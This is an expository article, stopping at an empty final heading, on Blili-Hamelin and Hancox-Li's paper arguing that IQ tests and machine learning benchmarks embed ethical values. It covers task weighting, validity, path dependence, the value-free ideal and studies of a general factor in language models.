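# Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li on Ethical Values in IQ Tests and Machine Learning Benchmarks

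## The 2023 paper and the two kinds of test it compares

*Making Intelligence: Ethical Values in IQ and ML Benchmarks* is a paper on the philosophy of measurement in artificial intelligence. Borhane Blili-Hamelin and Leif Hancox-Li published it in June 2023 at FAccT, a computing conference on fairness, accountability and transparency. The paper is about benchmarks, the standard tests that researchers in machine learning (ML, the branch of AI in which programs learn from data) use to compare their models. The authors argue that benchmarks, like IQ tests, depend on ethical, social and political values, and that no design could make them neutral. They also argue that researchers should state and defend the values behind a test instead of aiming for neutrality.

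Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li claim that IQ tests and machine learning benchmarks share a structure, in that both fix a set of tasks, score performance on them, and allow comparisons based on the scores. They accept that this resemblance proves nothing by itself. They do not claim that benchmarks descend from IQ tests, and they set aside the more familiar questions of whether machines think as people do and how well machines score on IQ tests written for people. They use the critical literature on IQ to find places where values may enter a test, and for each place they aim to show, from features of benchmarks alone, that the same difficulty arises. They also note that research on human intelligence, unlike benchmark research, looks for hereditary and environmental causes of differences in scores.

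### The authors and the versions of the text

Blili-Hamelin is an ethicist with a doctorate in philosophy from Columbia University. He is affiliated with the research institute Data & Society. According to its profile of him, *Borhane Blili-Hamelin*, he audits algorithms as a consultant and is an officer of the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance, the nonprofit behind a public database of flaws in AI systems. Hancox-Li has a doctorate in the history and philosophy of science from the University of Pittsburgh, and was a data scientist at the American bank Capital One when the paper appeared.

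They posted a first version in September 2022 under the title "Making Intelligence: Ethics, IQ, and ML Benchmarks". It was a position paper for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference that had been developing its ethics review since 2020. The conference's guidance covered topics such as the uses of research and the treatment of human subjects. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li wanted reviewers to examine the technical choices inside a benchmark as well. The abstract in the NeurIPS 2022 listing already contains the stronger claim that benchmark makers cannot avoid choosing values by trying to build something value-neutral.

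The FAccT version addresses a wider audience. The 2022 text's first recommendation was for people who run ethics reviews, while the 2023 text addresses researchers first and then reviewers, and comments on journals, funders and institutional review boards. It also adds a positive example, HELM, a large evaluation of language models from late 2022 whose makers openly discussed why they had picked their tasks. The two authors have kept working on the subject. The *Borhane Blili-Hamelin* page in dblp, a computer science bibliography, lists three later papers that they wrote together or with others, two on artificial general intelligence and one on a benchmark for moral judgment.

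### IQ tests and the general factor

In 1905, the psychologists Alfred Binet and Théodore Simon devised the first test that resembles a modern IQ test, a series of short, varied tasks. Compulsory schooling had brought children of very different abilities into French classrooms, and schools needed a way to identify those who required special teaching. In *New Methods for the Diagnosis of the Intellectual Level of Subnormals* (1905), Binet and Simon described the aim as finding out whether a child was "normal or retarded", in the vocabulary of the time.

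Francis Galton, an English scientist, had earlier tried to measure intelligence through the sharpness of the senses, as Henry Minton (1998) recounts in his introduction to the 1905 text. Binet and Simon instead made judgment, or good sense, the core of intelligence, and stressed how much a lack of it matters "for practical life", in a passage reproduced in New Learning Online's *Binet's Intelligence Test*. Their view of what people need in life seems to have helped determine what the test would measure.

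Binet did not design his test for fine rankings. Stephen Cave (2020) explains in *The Problem with Intelligence* that this use came later, in the United States. The Stanford psychologist Lewis Terman published an expanded version in 1916 and developed the intelligence quotient, or IQ, a term the German psychologist William Stern had coined. The quotient was originally a child's mental age divided by their actual age, times 100. Current tests compare a person with others of the same age and set the average at 100. These tests can contain up to 15 tasks, including vocabulary, visual puzzles and repeating digits.

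The usual argument for summarising performance on many tasks with one number goes back to *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured* (1904), by the English psychologist Charles Spearman. Spearman found that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. He inferred that the tests have a common element, which psychologists call the general factor, or *g*.

A small example shows what kind of quantity this is. Suppose that many people take three tests and that each pair of tests correlates at 0.5. Put every test on a scale where its scores have a variance, a measure of spread, of 1. The total variance is then 3. Now look for the weighted sum of the three scores that has the largest possible variance, on the condition that the squares of the weights add up to 1. Statisticians call this sum the first principal component. Since the tests are alike in their correlations,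 the best weights are equal, and the variance of the sum comes to 1 + 2 × 0.5, or 2. Its share of the total is

(1 + 2 × 0.5) / 3 = 2/3, or about 67%.

If the tests had no correlation at all, the share would be 1/3, which is what a single test carries anyway.

Factor analysis, a family of methods that explain correlations among many scores by a few unobserved variables, gives a lower figure for the same data. It separates the variance the tests share from the variance specific to each test, and the shared part here is 50% of the total. The principal component is larger because it also includes some of the variance specific to each test. For real IQ scores, Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li cite the psychologist Ian Deary's estimate that *g* accounts for up to nearly half of the variance.

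These percentages summarise correlations but don't identify their cause. For example, three tests could draw on six unrelated skills of equal weight: the first on skills 1, 2, 3 and 4, the second on 3, 4, 5 and 6, and the third on 5, 6, 1 and 2. Any two tests share two of their four skills, so they correlate at 0.5, and the first principal component again carries 67% of the variance, even though no skill is used in all three tests. A single underlying ability could produce the same correlations, and so could good schooling that raises some people's scores on everything. Researchers need a different kind of evidence to choose among such explanations.

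The American psychologist John Carroll later distinguished three levels at which people's performance varies. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li describe them as follows:

| Level | What varies between people | Example |
|---|---|---|
| General | Performance across all mental tasks | *g* |
| Domain | Performance on one family of tasks | Working memory |
| Specific task | Performance on the task at hand | Digit span: hearing a string of digits and repeating it |

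People with the same general score can therefore differ in working memory, and people with equally good working memory can differ in how well they repeat digits. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li consider the domain and the specific task especially relevant to machine learning, where benchmark designers have to decide which domains and tasks to cover.

### Benchmarks and leaderboards

Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li follow a 2021 paper by Deborah Raji and colleagues in defining a benchmark as one or more datasets together with a metric, which researchers use to compare how well AI models perform tasks. In the ImageNet image classification benchmark, for example, the dataset is a large collection of labelled photographs. The metric is accuracy, the share of photographs held back from training that a model labels correctly.

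A leaderboard is a table that ranks models by their benchmark scores. If the benchmark has one task and one metric, the ranking follows from the results. If it has several tasks, someone must also decide how much each task counts. Suppose model A scores 90 on translation and 60 on arithmetic, while model B scores 70 and 76. With equal weights, A leads 75 to 73. If arithmetic counts for 60% of the total, B leads 73.6 to 72.

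According to Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li, influential benchmarks help determine which tasks researchers work on and which methods become dominant. A benchmark score measures how a system performed on some data and also marks the system as better or worse than its competitors.

### The philosophical terms

Philosophers call a concept "thick" if it both describes and evaluates. Calling someone open-minded, for example, describes how that person tends to respond to new evidence and also praises them. Health and well-being are thick concepts too. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li hold that intelligence is a thick concept when it means something that comes in degrees, as when one person or program is more intelligent than another. They leave aside the all-or-nothing sense, as in the question of whether intelligent life exists on other planets.

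They also criticise a broader view about how values should figure in science. Epistemic values are considerations that favour reaching the truth. The historian of science Thomas Kuhn listed five: accuracy, simplicity, consistency, breadth of scope and fruitfulness. Scientists need such values to choose between theories that fit the same data. Ethical, social and political values, such as fairness or the welfare of patients, are non-epistemic. Here, a decision is value-laden if it depends on non-epistemic values and not on evidence alone.

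According to the value-free ideal, only evidence and epistemic values should decide which scientific claims researchers accept. Ethical values can still determine which diseases to study or which experiments on people to forbid, as long as they do not influence whether a hypothesis is accepted. Charles Mills (2006), in *Comments on Anderson*, describes value-free inquiry, with an exception for cognitive values, as the classic positivist position. It has since lost ground. Mariko Nihei, in a Japanese-language study of feminist empiricism, reports that most participants in the recent debate allow non-epistemic values at least some legitimate role even in testing and accepting hypotheses. This supports a general view of science but does not settle what happens in any particular test of intelligence.

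One reason for the shift is inductive risk, the risk of accepting a false claim or rejecting a true one. Take the claim that a model reads medical scans safely, and let *p* be the probability, given the evidence, that the claim is true. If a hospital simply compares expected harms, it should accept the claim when (1 − *p*) times the harm of wrongly accepting it is less than *p* times the harm of wrongly rejecting it. So *p* must exceed 50% if both mistakes are equally harmful, and 95% if wrongly accepting the claim is nineteen times as harmful. The hospital cannot learn from the scans how bad a missed tumour is compared with a delay in adopting a useful tool. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li conclude that ethical values should influence how much evidence scientists demand when mistakes have serious social consequences.

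Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li think ethical values should inform which tasks and standards researchers choose, but that only epistemic values should govern how researchers then evaluate the results.

### Anderson and Cave

Most of this apparatus comes to the paper through feminist philosophy of science. The tradition's central idea, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Epistemology and Philosophy of Science*, is situated knowledge, meaning knowledge that reflects the knower's particular perspective. *Making Intelligence* relies above all on Elizabeth Anderson's *Situated knowledge and the interplay of value judgments and evidence* (2002). Anderson says that feminist philosophers of science hold that scientific work favours some social and political values over others, and that scientists should not aim at neutrality between them. *Making Intelligence* likewise makes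 one claim about how tests are and another about how they should be, and it takes its main arguments about values in IQ research from Anderson.

The other main source is Cave, a philosopher at the University of Cambridge, who argues that people have often used the concept of intelligence to justify social hierarchies. Aristotle argued that those who possess reason should rule and that those who lack it are slaves by nature. European colonial powers later made similar arguments about the peoples they conquered. Galton coined the term "eugenics" for improving human stock by selective breeding, and intelligence tests became the eugenics movement's chief tool for deciding who was fit to have children. During the First World War, American psychologists tested 1.75 million army recruits. One of the psychologists, Carl Brigham, used the data in 1923 to rank racial groups, with "Nordic" people at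 the top. He later admitted that his analysis was baseless, but by then it had contributed to racial segregation and stricter immigration laws.

Cave takes no position on the science of general intelligence, and he grants that the misuse of tests does not discredit the whole field of mental measurement. He also does not propose giving up the word "intelligence". His suggestions about AI mostly concern attitudes. For example, he thinks the old association between intelligence and the right to rule may help explain why people fear enslavement by superintelligent machines.

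A history of misuse cannot show that values are built into a test, since people can put a sound measure to bad use. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li add to Cave an account of particular design decisions. Someone has to choose the tasks and decide what will count as evidence of construct validity, which is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. They also discuss path dependence, in which early choices make later alternatives harder to adopt, so that a field may keep a benchmark or a type of model mainly because it started with it. If ethical values enter through decisions like these, they are present even in a benchmark that nobody has misused.

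## The argument that values enter IQ tests and benchmarks

Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li take up task selection, validity and path dependence in turn, looking at IQ tests first and then at benchmarks.

### Choosing and weighting tasks

No intelligence test covers every mental ability, so psychologists have to decide which abilities matter. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li follow Anderson in tying this decision to the thick concept of intelligence. People disagree about which abilities deserve the praise that the word carries, both between cultures and among experts within a single culture. The choice also depends on how the test will be used. Binet and Simon built their test for schools, and a psychologist assessing patients or job applicants would have reason to pick other tasks.

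Some psychologists try to avoid the problem by defining intelligence as *g*. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li reply that *g* covers only the most general of Carroll's three levels. They cite Deary's observation that, at the level of domains such as working memory, the number, names and content of the domains vary with the set of tests. They add that technical considerations alone cannot show whether a quantity is significant enough to study.

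For benchmarks, Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li start from the argument against a universal test in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021). The title comes from a children's book about a museum that claims to contain everything, but whose last door, marked "Everything Else", leads outside. Raji and colleagues argue that a dataset is equally limited, however large it is. ImageNet's creators wanted to map the whole world of objects, but 45% of the images in its 2011 version came from the United States, and only about 2% came from China and India combined. Searching in Hindi instead of English would have produced very different pictures of weddings and spices. If no benchmark can include everything, someone has to decide what to include.

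In *SuperGLUE*, Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2019) describe how they made this decision for a benchmark of English language understanding. They asked other researchers for proposals, received about 30 and ended up with eight tasks. A task had to be too hard for current systems but solvable by most college-educated English speakers, so they excluded anything that required specialist knowledge, such as medical notes. Each task also needed a suitable licence, public training data and an automatic score. They averaged the eight task scores to get the overall score, weighting the tasks equally because they lacked "a fair criterion" for any other weighting.

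But weighting the tasks equally gives some abilities more weight than others. Four of the eight tasks involve answering questions, two involve judging whether one statement follows from another, one involves identifying the meaning of a word in context, and one involves identifying what a pronoun refers to. Question answering therefore makes up 50% of the score and pronouns 12.5%. If the designers had first averaged within each type of task, each type would have counted for 25%.

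Liang, Bommasani and colleagues were more open about their priorities for HELM in *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022). They write that benchmarks "encode values and priorities". They mapped the possible uses of language models and the qualities people might want in them, then chose a subset, favouring tasks that users encounter directly. The first release had 16 core scenarios, each combining a task, a subject area and a language. It had seven kinds of metric: accuracy, calibration (whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right), robustness, fairness, bias, toxicity and efficiency. They measured 98 of the 112 possible pairings of scenario and metric. They also listed what was missing, including medical, financial and educational text, and called their priorities for filling the gaps "deeply subjective".

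The additional metrics sometimes change how good a model looks. On a set of questions about stories, a model from Microsoft and NVIDIA had the third-highest accuracy, at 72.6%, but this dropped to 38.9% when Liang and colleagues added changes such as typing errors to the text. Across all scenarios, however, accuracy, robustness and fairness correlated strongly, and one OpenAI model came first on all three. HELM also remained narrow in places. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024) describes it as far ahead of standard practice, but notes that its only dataset for sentiment analysis consists of English film reviews.

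Anyone who wants a single ranking still has to weight the results. Suppose model A scores 90 on coding and 50 on detecting toxic language, while model B scores 70 and 75. With equal weights, B leads 72.5 to 70. If coding has a weight of 0.7 and toxicity detection 0.3, A leads 78 to 71.5. The two models tie when coding counts for about 56% of the total, and no further testing would show whether the right weight lies above or below that point. A software company and the moderator of a children's forum could reasonably disagree about the right weight. Liang and colleagues accept that calling one model better than another requires this kind of judgment.

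*Position* (2026), a paper on how evaluation scores go out of date, provides a real example. It ranks 54 models on ten HELM Lite scenarios, first by average score and then by score on the weakest task, and the two top fives have no model in common. On another leaderboard, HELM Capabilities, the two top fives share four models. The HELM Lite result is probably an extreme case, because the weakest task was consistently translation, so ranking by the weakest task was close to ranking by translation alone. The translation metric, BLEU, measures overlap with human translations and is low even for good systems.

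Some choices about aggregation are more technical. HELM originally ranked models by mean win rate, which is the share of other models that a model beats, averaged over scenarios. This avoids averaging numbers on different scales, but it makes the ranking depend on which models are included. *Efficient Benchmarking of Language Models* (2023) reports that adding a weaker model to HELM changed the order of two stronger ones. For example, suppose X beats Y on three of five tasks, so X leads 60% to 40%. Now add Z, which comes last on those three tasks and finishes between Y and X on the other two. X still has 60%, but Y now has 70% and ranks first.

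*How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) reports that HELM Capabilities switched to a mean score in 2025, partly for this reason. It also finds that large gains on a few tasks can change a ranking based on mean scores. Designers can weigh these advantages and drawbacks without consulting ethical values, but they still have to decide how much each task should count.

### Choosing what makes a test valid

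Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li use "internal validity" for a measure's consistency with itself and "external validity" for its relation to things outside the test. Psychologists usually use these terms differently. For them, a study has internal validity if it supports a causal conclusion, for example that a new teaching method, rather than the children's age, raised their marks. They call a test's agreement with itself "internal consistency" and treat it as part of reliability.

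The kinds of external validity in the paper can be illustrated with an imaginary benchmark for reading comprehension:

| Kind of validity | Question about the benchmark |
|---|---|
| Content | Do its tasks match a coherent theory of reading comprehension? |
| Convergent | Do its scores agree with other accepted tests of reading? |
| Hypothesis | Do its scores support interesting claims, such as which training data improves reading? |
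| Predictive | Do models with high scores do better at related work, such as summarising contracts? |
| Consequential | What effects does using the scores have? |

Psychologists rely heavily on predictive validity to validate IQ tests. Arthur Jensen, an American psychologist who defended IQ testing, held that a test is valid if it improves predictions of performance in a larger and more important area of life. Researchers therefore report how IQ correlates with school results, occupation and health. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li argue that these outcomes matter to researchers because people value them. A person who cares nothing about school could confirm that IQ correlates with school results. But whether this correlation supports calling the test a good measure of intelligence depends on whether success at school is something intelligence ought to produce.

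Machine learning researchers often use no outside outcome. As with ImageNet, they report accuracy on data held back from training, which shows how well a model handles more data of the same kind. A model that reads medical scans could do well on such a test and still fail on scans from another hospital. Researchers who test on unfamiliar data have to choose that data, for example by deciding which languages a model should handle or which surroundings a robot should be able to navigate. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li think that ignoring outside phenomena and selecting some of them are both value-laden choices.

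They also think that poor choices about validity can do direct harm. Systems said to predict "criminality" or detect emotions may reproduce the labels in their training data very accurately, even though those labels are poor measures of criminality or emotion.

Deciding what score is acceptable raises the problem of inductive risk. Raji and colleagues quote the machine learning researcher Kiri Wagstaff, who notes that 80% accuracy might be enough for classifying irises, but someone who plans to eat a mushroom may need 99% or more. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, medical researchers likewise routinely stop clinical trials early and accept weaker statistical evidence when the results are dramatic and waiting would seriously harm patients.

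### Path dependence

A test can also change the conditions that later tests measure. Suppose two children of equal ability score 98 and 102 by chance, and their school gives extra teaching to everyone above 100. If the teaching raises scores by five points, the children might later score 100 and 105. The first test would then seem to have detected a difference that the extra teaching created.

Following Anderson, Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li point to similar mechanisms behind differences in scores between Black and white Americans. Teachers' false beliefs about Black students' potential may discourage those students. Stereotype threat, in which the fear of confirming a stereotype about one's group lowers performance, may have a similar effect. They do not estimate how much of the difference these mechanisms explain. A school could test the simpler case of the two children by using a lottery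 to assign the extra teaching.

In machine learning, methods that do well on popular benchmarks attract money, researchers and software, which in turn help them do well on later benchmarks. Raji and colleagues give historical evidence that tests can steer research in this way, describing how chess led AI researchers in the 1960s to concentrate on searching through sequences of moves and to neglect other problems and approaches. SuperGLUE's designers tried to influence methods by preferring tasks with simple inputs and outputs, so that nobody would have an incentive to build a complicated model for a single task.

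Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li also draw on the computer scientist Sara Hooker, who coined the phrase "hardware lottery" for cases in which an idea succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software. They cite Mostafa Dehghani and colleagues, who in 2021 described a "benchmark lottery", in which a method can look better than its rivals because of the tasks a benchmark happens to include.

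None of this shows that the successful methods are worse than the neglected ones. BERT, an early language model based on the transformer (the type of neural network behind current language models), scored 80.2 on SuperGLUE's predecessor GLUE, against 66.5 for a system based on an older method, ELMo. The difference could come from a better method, a benchmark that suited it, or both. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li say that nobody knows whether Bayesian models, which represent uncertainty with explicit probabilities, could match neural networks if they received the same investment. Some researchers have proposed adjusting scores for computing power and the effort spent on tuning a model, but this cannot account for the years of work that have gone into neural networks.

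Researchers therefore have to decide whether to compare methods as they stand or to estimate how they would perform with equal support. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li argue that this choice is partly ethical because a field that relies on very similar models carries social risks. They do not say which option is correct.

Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li describe another feedback loop, involving a dataset's categories. If a benchmark sorts photographs of people by gender, developers will build models that reproduce its categories. People who want those models to classify them correctly may then adjust their appearance, and later photographs will fit the categories better. This is plausible, but the last steps are a conjecture about how people might behave, and they report no measurements of it.

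### Does the argument work without IQ?

Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li meant their points about benchmarks to hold without the comparison to IQ tests. Their claim that designers have to make choices clearly does, because the makers of SuperGLUE had to select and weight its tasks regardless of how IQ tests work.

It is harder to show that these choices depend on ethical values. SuperGLUE's designers mention licences, formats and difficulty, and HELM's change of averaging method had statistical reasons. Evidence did not dictate these decisions, but practical convenience may have. Anderson herself makes a related point about science in general in her Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry. She agrees with the philosopher Kristen Intemann that the gap between evidence and theory leaves room for social values but does not prove that scientists need them.

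Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li could answer that a choice made for convenience still has ethical consequences. Leaving medical notes out of an influential benchmark, for example, gives researchers less reason to work on them. This is a good argument for the second half of their claim, that ethics should be considered when choosing tasks, but weaker support for the first half, that ethical values already determine the choice.

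A defender of the value-free ideal could also say that choosing tasks is like choosing which disease to study, a choice that the ideal lets ethical values guide. The best reply relies on the thick concept. In the example of the two models, A scores 90 on coding under any weighting. But whether A is the "more capable" model depends on whether the weight on coding is below 56%, so the weights are part of what that claim means. The argument is therefore strong for broad claims about ability and much weaker for a narrow test whose makers report only the result. Raji and colleagues recommend narrower tests, although they also hold that no dataset is neutral.

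The comparison with IQ is weakest on path dependence. A child who learns that a test has ranked her low may lose confidence. Anderson's encyclopedia entry describes this general mechanism, in which people who accept a description of themselves change to fit it. A model does not react this way to its place on a leaderboard, and the feedback instead runs through the decisions of researchers and funders. The harm also differs. A low score can keep a child from getting a good education, but neglecting a method is no injustice to the method, and any ethical harm falls on the people who use or live with the systems that replace it. The gender example is closer to the IQ case because the benchmark's categories may affect the people they describe.

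### The recommendations

Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li ask benchmark developers to discuss the ethical risks of task selection, validity standards and path dependence in the benchmark's documentation, an impact statement or the paper itself. A hospital could then look for a benchmark whose makers had studied the consequences of using its scores. They also ask researchers to stop treating scores as value-neutral indicators of capability, and ethics reviewers to examine the technical choices inside a benchmark. Addressing path dependence requires collective action, since a single developer cannot change which methods attract investment. One option they raise is to give less popular approaches more attention when distributing research funds.

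Some work since 2025 addresses the same problems, though this doesn't prove that the recommendations influenced it. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* treats the averaging rule as a choice that designers should justify, mainly by how easily someone could manipulate the ranking. *The Trust Paradox* (2026), a small study of how computer scientists use leaderboards, recommends detailed results by domain instead of a single combined ranking. Seven of its eight participants wanted leaderboards to show what models cost to use. *Utility is in the Eye of the User* (2020) had already called for leaderboards to report model size and energy efficiency, because their rankings ignore the resources needed to make predictions.

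Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li also hope that benchmark researchers will explore what Anderson calls the "epistemological standpoint of justice". In research on human intelligence, this means investigating what members of all groups would need to develop their full potential, and what prevents them. Researchers would still have to answer these questions with evidence, for instance from studies of teachers' expectations or trials of social reforms. For machine learning, Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li ask which measures would help different groups thrive alongside AI systems, and which might reinforce harm to vulnerable groups. Here the focus is on the people affected by the tested systems rather than on the test-takers.

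A result from HELM is a small example of where such research could start. Liang and colleagues tested how well models predict the text of tweets, using a measure on which lower is better. The best model, Meta's OPT, scored 1.506 on tweets in White English and 2.114 on tweets in African American English, about 40% worse. An overall average would have hidden this gap. Researchers working from Anderson's standpoint would then ask what causes the gap and what would close it.

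## The argument that general ability can be measured neutrally

Nobody seems to have published a reply devoted to *Making Intelligence*, and the best opposing arguments come from people who were not answering it. Some are philosophers who defended the value-free ideal, mostly decades earlier. They hold that scientists may use values to choose a question but not to decide its answer. Others are researchers who look for a general factor in test scores. Such a factor might make it possible to define general ability without choosing which abilities matter most.

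### Values in the question, facts in the answer

The value-free ideal has always allowed values to influence which topics scientists choose. The philosopher Heather Douglas, in *Values in Science*, traces the ideal's modern form to the Cold War. She notes that Max Weber, an important precursor, thought science needed values to direct attention to what is significant. By 1950, philosophers assigned such influences to the "logic of discovery" and kept them out of the "logic of justification", the reasoning that supports a claim once someone has proposed it. Hugh Lacey, a more recent defender of the ideal, criticises agricultural research for putting far more effort into mass-marketed genetically modified crops than into local ecological methods, but he holds that social values should play no part in accepting or rejecting a theory.

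A defender of this view can accept nearly everything Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li say about task selection. SuperGLUE's designers chose eight tasks, and other designers would have chosen differently. But once the tasks, answer keys and averaging rule are fixed, a model's score is a matter of fact, and two people with opposite politics can run the test and get the same number.

According to the argument from inductive risk, scientists make value judgments when they accept an answer as well as when they choose a question. Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis. A scientist who accepts one must therefore judge that the evidence is strong enough, and that judgment depends on how bad a mistake would be. Douglas, a critic of the value-free ideal, describes two replies. Richard Jeffrey said that scientists need not accept or reject hypotheses, since they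 can state probabilities and leave the decision to others. Isaac Levi said that scientists should follow shared rules of inference, which favour qualities such as simplicity and explanatory power, and should ignore social consequences when they assess a claim.

Jeffrey's reply applies well to benchmarks. If a model classifies 900 of 1,000 medical scans correctly, its developers can report 90% accuracy, with a sampling margin of about two points either way, and let each hospital decide whether that is good enough.

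Rudner anticipated this argument and pointed out that scientists must still decide whether they have enough support for the probabilities they report. The same problem can arise with a benchmark's labels. Suppose two radiologists disagree about 40 of the scans, and the model sides with the first radiologist on all 40. If it scores 90% by the first radiologist's labels, it scores 86% by the second's.

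Douglas describes a real dispute of this kind, in which toxicologists examined liver slides from rats given dioxin, a pollutant. Over 12 years, three sets of evaluations differed on which slides showed cancerous changes. Douglas thinks weighing the harm of each possible mistake can help scientists decide how sure they need to be before classifying a slide. A follower of Jeffrey could publish a separate score for each radiologist, but this becomes impractical when thousands of labels involve judgment. Inductive risk can therefore affect the score, although it matters much less for a test with clear answers, such as arithmetic.

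Thick concepts are a harder problem for the defender, because whether one model is "more capable" than another depends on how much each task counts. The defender could avoid this problem by reporting only the separate scores, but would then have to give up claims that benchmark designers want to make. SuperGLUE's designers, for example, presented it as a measure of progress toward general-purpose language understanding.

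### What Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li concede

Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li concede a good deal to the value-free ideal. They say in their conclusion that value-neutrality still has a role because research must produce reliable empirical knowledge to be valuable. Ethical values may help decide background questions, such as which tasks to include, but they should not influence the evaluation that follows. For example, concern about children's forums can justify including a test of toxic language, but a designer may not raise a model's score because she admires the company that made it.

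This seems to conflict with their support for the argument from inductive risk, according to which ethical values may influence how much evidence a claim needs. The most natural way to reconcile the two is to treat the standard of evidence as one of the background questions. A team could decide in advance that a model must classify 99% of scans correctly before they call it safe, because a missed tumour can be fatal. The team would then apply that standard whatever result they hoped for.

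Douglas draws the line differently. She allows ethical values an indirect role in assessing evidence, where they help determine whether the evidence is sufficient. She rules out a direct role, where wanting a claim to be true counts as a reason to believe it. Under her rule, the toxicologists could consider the harm of errors while reading the slides.

The remaining disagreement is fairly narrow, since both sides accept that people choose the tasks based on their values and that no one may distort the results. They disagree about whether scientists should decide how much evidence is enough, or should report probabilities and leave that decision to others. They also disagree about whether a claim about general ability can be separated from the choices behind the test. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li have the better argument on this second point as long as designers choose the weights. A statistical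 definition of general ability might change that.

### Replacing intelligence with *g*

The psychologists Russell Warne and Cassidy Burningham proposed such a definition in a 2019 paper that reported finding *g* in 31 non-Western nations. As Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li describe the proposal, researchers can avoid disputes over what counts as intelligence by studying *g* instead, because its boundaries are a matter of "statistical observation". Social scientists often handle thick concepts this way, by replacing an everyday term with a technical one.

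The proposal is attractive because the correlations among the tests determine how much each test counts, so nobody has to decide how much vocabulary matters compared with visual puzzles. The choice of tests may also matter less than it seems. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, cites evidence that independently designed sets of tests for people produce general factors that correlate above 0.95. If so, psychologists with different ideas about what to test could still measure nearly the same thing.

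Several studies have found a similar pattern in language models, including *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023), *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026), and Krakauer's study.

| Study | Models | Tests | Method | Variance due to the general factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
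| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | Factor analysis with a general factor and a narrower one | 66% |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | Factor analysis without a structure fixed in advance | 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | Principal components | 90% |

The percentages are not directly comparable, partly because principal components tend to give higher figures than factor analysis.

Ilić and Gignac began with results for 3,862 models from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and removed near-copies until 591 remained. All 66 correlations among the 12 tests were positive and averaged 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 among tests given to people.

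Ilić and Gignac had expected to find four narrower abilities beneath the general factor: reasoning, mathematical knowledge, reading and specialist knowledge. That model produced negative variances, which are impossible, and a model with only one factor fitted poorly. They settled on a model with a general factor, a second factor for knowledge and reading combined, and three extra links between pairs of similar tests. They had also dropped some questions that did not correlate positively with the rest of the test they belonged to, which probably made the tests look more consistent.

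Haznitrama and colleagues needed only one factor for their ten benchmarks, and every benchmark had a correlation above 0.76 with that factor. They treat this as a limitation of current benchmarks, many of which seem to measure the same thing.

Krakauer collected scores for 39 models on 14 benchmarks, but more than half of the possible scores were missing. Only 19 models had results on all five of the main benchmarks, which cover general knowledge, school mathematics, competition mathematics, coding and graduate-level science.

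The "fall" in Krakauer's title is a fall in the share of variance explained by the first component. The models themselves kept improving. The share was 92% among seven models released between March 2023 and March 2024, and 77% among seven released over the next six months. Krakauer attributes this to AI companies first building larger versions of much the same system and later beginning to specialise. He also reports a drop to 64% on four benchmarks, but based on only four models, too few for a significance test.

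Even the drop from 92% to 77% is uncertain with so few models. Some of it may also come from the benchmarks becoming too easy, as the average score rose from 59% to 80% between the two periods. When most models score close to the maximum, chance differences make up more of the remaining variance, which weakens the correlations.

### Putting many benchmarks on one scale

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, start by assuming that a single number can describe a model's capability. They combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, using the equation

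score = σ(α(*C* − *D*)).

Here *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and α determines how steeply scores rise with capability. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that keeps the score between 0% and 100%. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. If its capability is one unit higher and α is 2, it scores 88%. Because many models have been tested on some of the same benchmarks, the method can compare two models that have no benchmark in common.

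The resulting scale predicts something outside the 38 benchmarks. Ho and colleagues compared it with models' time horizons, the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes people. Capability scores accounted for 85% of the variation in time horizons on a logarithmic scale, compared with a median of 62% for the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data. This is good evidence that a general score can be useful, even though Ho and colleagues say a single number cannot fully describe what a model can do.

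### Why the scores correlate

Factor analysis does not identify what causes a general factor, as the earlier example of three tests and six unrelated skills illustrates. In 1998 the philosopher Clark Glymour criticised *The Bell Curve*, a 1994 book about IQ and American society, for drawing causal conclusions from methods that could not support them. Krakauer distinguishes psychometric *g*, a statistical pattern, from psychological *g*, a single capacity that would explain it. Several theories accept only the first. In one, different abilities help each other develop, so they become correlated without a common source.

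Size is a plausible cause in language models. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the dominant factor in earlier studies is often a proxy for size. Kearns built a statistical model in which size influences several capabilities, which in turn influence the scores. This model fitted results from a public leaderboard better than ordinary factor models did, and the dominant factor disappeared.

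Ilić and Gignac found a correlation of 0.54 between the general factor and a model's number of parameters, the values adjusted during training. In a simple linear analysis, parameter count would account for about 29% of the variation in general ability. Other causes could explain the rest, but parameter count is an incomplete measure of scale, since developers can also use more data and computing power.

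Newer models also tend to be better at everything. To check whether this explains the general factor, Krakauer removed the average improvement over time from each benchmark. The first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%, but all ten correlations remained positive. Progress over time makes the factor look stronger than it is, but doesn't fully explain it.

### Which tests and which models

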